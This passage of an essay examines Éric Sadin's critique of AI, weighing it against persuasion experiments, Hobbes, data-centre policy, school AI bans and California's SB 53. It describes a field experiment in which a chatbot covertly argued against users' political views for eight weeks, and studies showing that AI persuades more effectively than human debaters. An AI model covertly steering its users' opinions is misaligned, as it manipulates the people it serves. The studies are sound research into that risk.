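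The proof fits the idea of anhumanity better than it fits *thanatologos*. When Aaronson wrote, hardly anyone understood any of the new proofs, and one of the people best placed to understand this one needed a machine to explain it to her. The same thing happened on a larger scale in November, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. With the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) was making fun of "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021 that expresses much the same view of language models as Sadin's. But he also expected mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. They do intend to make that effort, although Sadin's history of consent would lead one to expect less of them. Moshkovitz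 imagined a "heavenly" future for mathematicians with creative ideas that AI could help to check and carry out.

### How far chatbots change minds

Sadin's prediction about influence has better support, at least in experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiment, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about fourteen minutes with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters, although the debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

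The AI's advantage seems to have come more from the quantity of information it supplied than from finding the words that would touch a particular person, which is the reason Sadin gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. However, the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade by supplying information, so they did not test the intimate approach that Sadin fears.

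In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The AI's behavior in these experiments was closer to persuasion. But a reader who receives 294 words of facts and figures at once has little chance to check them before replying, so Sadin's older complaint about speed applies.

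A field experiment gave much less support to his picture of a companion that steers people quietly and continuously. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers concluded that experiments like Hackenburg's probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also found no evidence of such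 persuasion outside studies, although any political campaign could use the technology.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot can wear down people's political opinions without their noticing. They are less informative about shopping, which Sadin considers the main purpose of the guidance. People who ask which mattress to buy or whether to leave a job are in a situation more like the open conversation than the covert one, but they chose to seek advice, whereas the researchers assigned their participants to the debate.

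## How collective choices pass to companies, and what Sadin proposes

Sadin worries that people will stop seeing the point of arguing. This concerns him more than campaigns that use AI to persuade voters, which still assume that people will argue and then vote. If a system outputs the best course of action, anyone who disagrees seems to be delaying an efficient result, and a council's hours of debate seem wasted. As Sutherland summarises it, automated administration of behaviour gradually replaces the disagreement that democracy depends on.

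Suppose a town can afford one new bus route. One option would save 500 commuters four minutes each per day, or 2,000 minutes in total. The other would spare 40 elderly residents a half-hour walk, or 1,200 minutes. Software set to save the most time will select the commuter route, and its arithmetic will be correct. But the councillors might think that sparing an eighty-year-old a half-hour walk matters more than saving a commuter four minutes, and no calculation can settle that. Someone had to choose total time as the goal, and it may have been the company that sold the software. If the council simply adopts the result, that choice takes effect without a vote.

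Navarro's review for À contretemps describes a case from his village. A municipal groundskeeper was enjoying planning the information boards for a future arboretum when his superior told him to stop, because AI would do the job faster and better. The boards were a way for the village to describe its own trees, but in Navarro's account the superior considered only speed and quality. But the superior made this decision, and the villagers could still have asked him to defend it.

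### The algorithmic Leviathan

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no common power over them live in a war of all against all. To escape it, they agree with one another to hand the use of force to a sovereign, who keeps the peace. Sadin sees AI as another way of organising common affairs, but in this one people give up their own reasoning. Sutherland explains that Sadin also thinks they get much less in return. Hobbes's subjects gain the safety that makes every other activity possible, whereas the algorithmic Leviathan has only "profitable and utilitarian aims".

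Sadin overstates the contrast, because Hobbes also expected subjects to accept the sovereign's judgment in public disputes. But Hobbes's sovereign was a king or an assembly, and everyone knew who it was. D'Addario (2020), an Argentine journalist who reported on the 2018 book for Página/12, quotes Sadin as saying that the new Leviathan never shows its whole face. Sadin concludes that people cannot confront it as they confronted older institutions. Pizarro Contreras points out that Hobbes's Leviathan was fearsome, while Sadin's seems friendly. It takes the form of smart cities, well-chosen Netflix suggestions and obliging assistants such as Alexa, but it keeps its power to coerce.

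Sadin is inconsistent about whether people agreed to this. In 2018 he wrote that the systems had acquired their power to decide without people's consent. In 2025 he describes a tacit contract in which people gave up their faculties for comfort. The two statements are compatible if people consented to each small convenience but never to the combined result. A driver who installs Waze agrees to a quicker journey. She doesn't agree to let the app send thousands of cars down a residential street, and neither do the people who live there. This is the most plausible version of Sadin's political claim, but it describes a familiar problem. Towns deal with unwanted traffic by closing streets and setting speed limits, which requires a public authority.

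### Techno-liberalism and its spread

Companies benefit from this order through what Sadin calls techno-liberalism. In *El desierto de nosotros mismos*, he writes that the digital industry became part of people's lives by making them easier, which appealed to a weakness in "our lazy nature". He adds that others bear the burden of this ease, including warehouse staff, delivery riders, call-centre workers and people in poorer countries who label data for very low wages.

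Sadin's 2016 book, as Pizarro Contreras summarises it, traces this economy to San Francisco in the 1960s. The counterculture there wanted to free individuals from industrial capitalism, while the University of California was training experts for the military and its suppliers. When the counterculture broke up around 1970, its hopes for personal freedom moved into computing and became a business over the following decades. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, concern with national security encouraged data collection on a huge scale, with Google at its centre. From 2007, the smartphone brought the economy of apps and personalised offers.

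Silicolonisation is the spread of this model, and it differs from ordinary colonisation because governments ask for it. Politicians around the world have promoted local "valleys" and start-up incubators. Sadin compares the start-up to a cute little animal that, as it grows, tries to crush its competitors and conquer the world. He thinks the politicians are weakening themselves. According to D’Addario, he warns of a "platform state" that withdraws from public life and merely regulates it, as a processor would. Moderate governments that automate administration for efficiency satisfy free-market radicals who want a smaller state. Sadin's main example was Emmanuel Macron's wish for a nation that thinks and acts like a start-up. When Perfil interviewed him in November 2026, the example was Javier Milei's project of an "agentic state" in Argentina. The name comes from AI agents, which are programs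 that carry out tasks on their own.

Macron's data-centre policy fits only part of Sadin's account. In *La sommation technologique*, Regnauld (2026) recalls that Macron announced 109 billion euros for new data centres in France, most of it private money, around the time of the official AI summit in Paris in February 2025. By courting investors on this scale, Macron is helping the industry spread. But he isn't withdrawing from economic life, and voters can hold him responsible for the policy, so the announcement is better evidence for silicolonisation than for the platform state.

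In the 2025 book, Sadin calls the result "total power", a term he insists on printing in capital letters, and describes the force behind it as all-knowing. Total power goes further than the algorithmic Leviathan, which organised common affairs, because it also influences the people who might debate them, partly through linguistic capitalism. In a passage quoted in À contretemps, Sadin writes that total power belongs to no order known until now and exceeds existing categories of understanding. This makes the claim hard to test, since almost any form of influence could count as a sign of it. The term "all-knowing" also does not fit the experiment in which a chatbot argued covertly for eight weeks and barely changed people's political opinions.

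### Four parties without a common plan

Sadin told Libération in October 2025 that a coalition of four groups is responsible. Technology firms build the systems for profit. Politicians support them because they believe digital innovation is capitalism's bright future. Companies and public bodies use them to cut costs, and billions of individuals use them because they make life easier and provide constant distraction.

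This is why he rejects the fashionable word "technofascism". Fascism, he says, is a century old and involves authoritarian rule and the imposition of a single order, whereas the present situation depends on interests that happen to coincide. He finds it childish to cast the technology industry's leaders as big bad wolves. People who use the word are often thinking of the close relationship between technology executives and Donald Trump's government, and Sadin's definition doesn't settle how authoritarian that relationship is. But his analysis does explain why replacing a few executives would change little, since their successors would have the same eager customers.

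In 2018 Sadin wrote of an "implacable alliance" between industry, political leaders, much of the scientific world and assorted interest groups. Sutherland objects that the facts don't support such unity of purpose, since digital companies compete, often cynically, and try to become monopolies, and much of what they have produced came about by chance. He also finds it remarkable that such a fierce critic takes the boasts of entrepreneurs and engineers at face value. If a company claims that its software can manage a whole city without error, for example, a critic who warns of flawless automated cities is repeating that claim. Thibault Le Texier made a related complaint in the journal Quaderni in 2014–15, when he compared Sadin's work to a "science-fiction essay" built from "essentially non-scientific materials".

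Sadin's 2025 account largely answers the point about unity, because each party needs only its own motive. Google and OpenAI can compete for every customer while both push AI into schools. Pizarro Contreras had already suggested something similar, noting that technology often develops as a series of solutions to limited problems, whose combined effects are unexpected. Yet Sadin's publisher, L'échappée, still promotes the older version. It describes the automation of the world as the product of engineers' views and the limitless ambition of the technology "empire", and says that nobody decided on this automation democratically.

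A coalition of interests is also easier to break than an implacable alliance. An office worker may enjoy using a chatbot until her employer replaces her with one, and a politician who praised innovation may then want her vote. Sadin's four parties leave room for such conflicts, but he says little about them. Ouellet noticed that the 2021 book left out social classes, and Sadin's account of the fourth party here has the same gap. Perfil took its headline from Sadin's remark that nobody can be anti-capitalist or refuse to fly and then use ChatGPT or Claude. The criticism is fair to someone who uses them for amusement, but much less fair to an employee whose boss requires it.

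The account of interests also leaves the objection about boasts unanswered, because people can have good reasons to buy a system that does less than the seller promised. Sadin needs evidence of what the systems actually do in offices and town halls, and their sellers' ambitions are not evidence of that.

### Why he prefers refusal to regulation

One chapter of the 2025 book is titled "the great illusion of regulation". Sadin told Verdú (2026), in the El País interview *Eric Sadin*, that generative AI should have been banned from the start. In the introduction to *El desierto de nosotros mismos*, he contrasts the outright ban that politicians and citizens might have demanded in December 2022 with the rush to use the new systems. Regulation usually assumes that a product will stay on the market. Someone who thinks that handing over language is harmful in itself would see that harm even in a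 chatbot that complies with every safety rule.

In the 2018 book, D'Addario reports, he similarly criticised privacy protesters for worrying only about their personal data and ignoring how the systems organise life. A warehouse's software can dictate each worker's next movement even if the warehouse has valid consent for every piece of data it collects. The politicians who would write the rules also belong to the four-party coalition that benefits from AI, which suggests a further reason for distrust.

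But a ban is also a law, which the same politicians would have to pass and officials would have to enforce. Sadin cannot consistently reject all legislation while regretting that no one banned ChatGPT. His argument works better against laws that accept a technology's purpose and correct only its side effects.

Sadin's own proposals begin with refusal. In 2018, in words Sutherland quotes, he was confident that "a multitude of concrete, sustained, and cumulative acts" could defeat the attack on human autonomy. He wanted people to act where the abuses take place, at work, in schools and in the law, and mostly outside representative politics. He did not want to answer Silicon Valley's utopia with another one. Warehouse employees, for example, know their workplace better than any minister does, and they can refuse to take orders from a scanner without waiting for an election. Sadin also believed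 that people and automated systems work at different speeds and toward different ends, and that the resulting friction would always give people chances to resist.

In *Faire sécession*, Sadin rejects insurrection, a return to the welfare state and a retreat into national sovereignty. According to Ouellet, he wants to "institutionalise the alternative" through the publicly funded collectives he proposes, which would somewhat resemble the French *zones à défendre*, sites that activists occupy to stop building projects. He also briefly proposes taxes on financial transactions and on the profits of large companies, starting with the digital giants.

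### The counter-summit and the closing programme

Sadin tried to bring such refusals together in February 2025, when France hosted its official summit. He organised a counter-summit in Paris at which private and public employees, journalists and people in cultural trades described what AI was doing to their work. He told Libération that a large crowd came and that the testimony showed employers treating human beings as a mere accounting variable. He called the event a world first, but admitted that the enthusiasm later collapsed like a soufflé.

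He wasn't alone in opposing the summit. Several French organisations signed a joint appeal against the direction AI was taking. Bortzmeyer (2025), a French internet engineer who usually agrees with them, thought the appeal was misdirected because it attributed too large a role to AI. The same doubt applies to Sadin. If a public service cuts its staff and installs a chatbot, the decision to spend less may have come first, and removing the chatbot would not bring the staff back.

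Because the momentum had faded, Sadin ended the 2025 book with a practical guide to seven demands he treats as non-negotiable and seven kinds of action. He wants people in many fields to take part in decisions that concern them instead of just watching. An advance list of contents from the publisher, L'échappée, included a chapter calling for "a Luddism of our time", after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. The published table of contents has no such chapter, and the book closes with "our conscience in actions".

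Sadin told Libération that a window of "two or three years" remained for this programme, which means until late 2027 or 2028. After that, he said, automation would be firmly established and it would be permanently too late. He did not say how to tell when that point had arrived. His views on employment do give a reason to hurry. He expects generative AI to take over service jobs without creating new ones to replace them, and workers can put pressure on an employer by refusing to work only while the employer needs them.

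Navarro wrote in À contretemps that Sadin no longer really seems to believe in his closing demands. The book gives grounds for this reading, because in the introduction Sadin confines any recovery to the margins, yet his demands form a programme for society as a whole.

The legal scholar David Forest raised a different objection in 2019. He argued that although Sadin dislikes libertarians, he proposes only that the people concerned should manage their own affairs, and so "unwittingly leads us back to the anti-political discourse of big tech". Sutherland, who quotes Forest, also asks how separate refusals can become more than heroic gestures. Ouellet doubts that local willpower can stand up to global finance and technology without the nation-state, which he considers the only power still able to oppose them.

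Sadin can reply that his collectives would receive public money and that laws often begin with people who refuse to put up with something. But his own examples also support his critics. He lists paid holidays and better public services among the gains that followed trade-union struggles. Strikes helped win these gains, but it took legislation to secure them for workers who had never been on strike.

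### Two school districts and a Californian law

Recent public decisions can help test whether AI has emptied politics of its content. In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on student use of generative AI. Education Week (2026) reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* that New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium applies to all students.

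These are refusals of the kind Sadin wants, in the field where he thinks the stakes are highest, and they count against the idea that public bodies can no longer say no. The authorities that run the schools made them, as Forest and Ouellet would have expected, and they cover far more children than individual teachers could have reached. But they came almost four years after ChatGPT was released, and they may not last. New York blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023, then lifted the block within months. A school rule also can't do much about a pupil who has a chatbot write an essay at home.

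California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fits Sadin's criticism of regulation better. Its main requirements are that developers of the most advanced models publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report safety incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The developers write the frameworks themselves. Full compliance would not prevent what Sadin fears, because the law still allows employers to let software reject job applicants and councils to adopt whatever a planning system recommends, and it does not address people who stop writing for themselves.

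A narrow law is still a political decision. California's legislators chose to deal with the gravest dangers first, and they or their successors can go further. The law's protection for whistleblowers also connects two approaches that Sadin tends to keep apart. An engineer who reports a serious danger at her company is performing one of the concrete acts Sadin proposes, and she has a better chance of keeping her job because a legislature voted to protect her.
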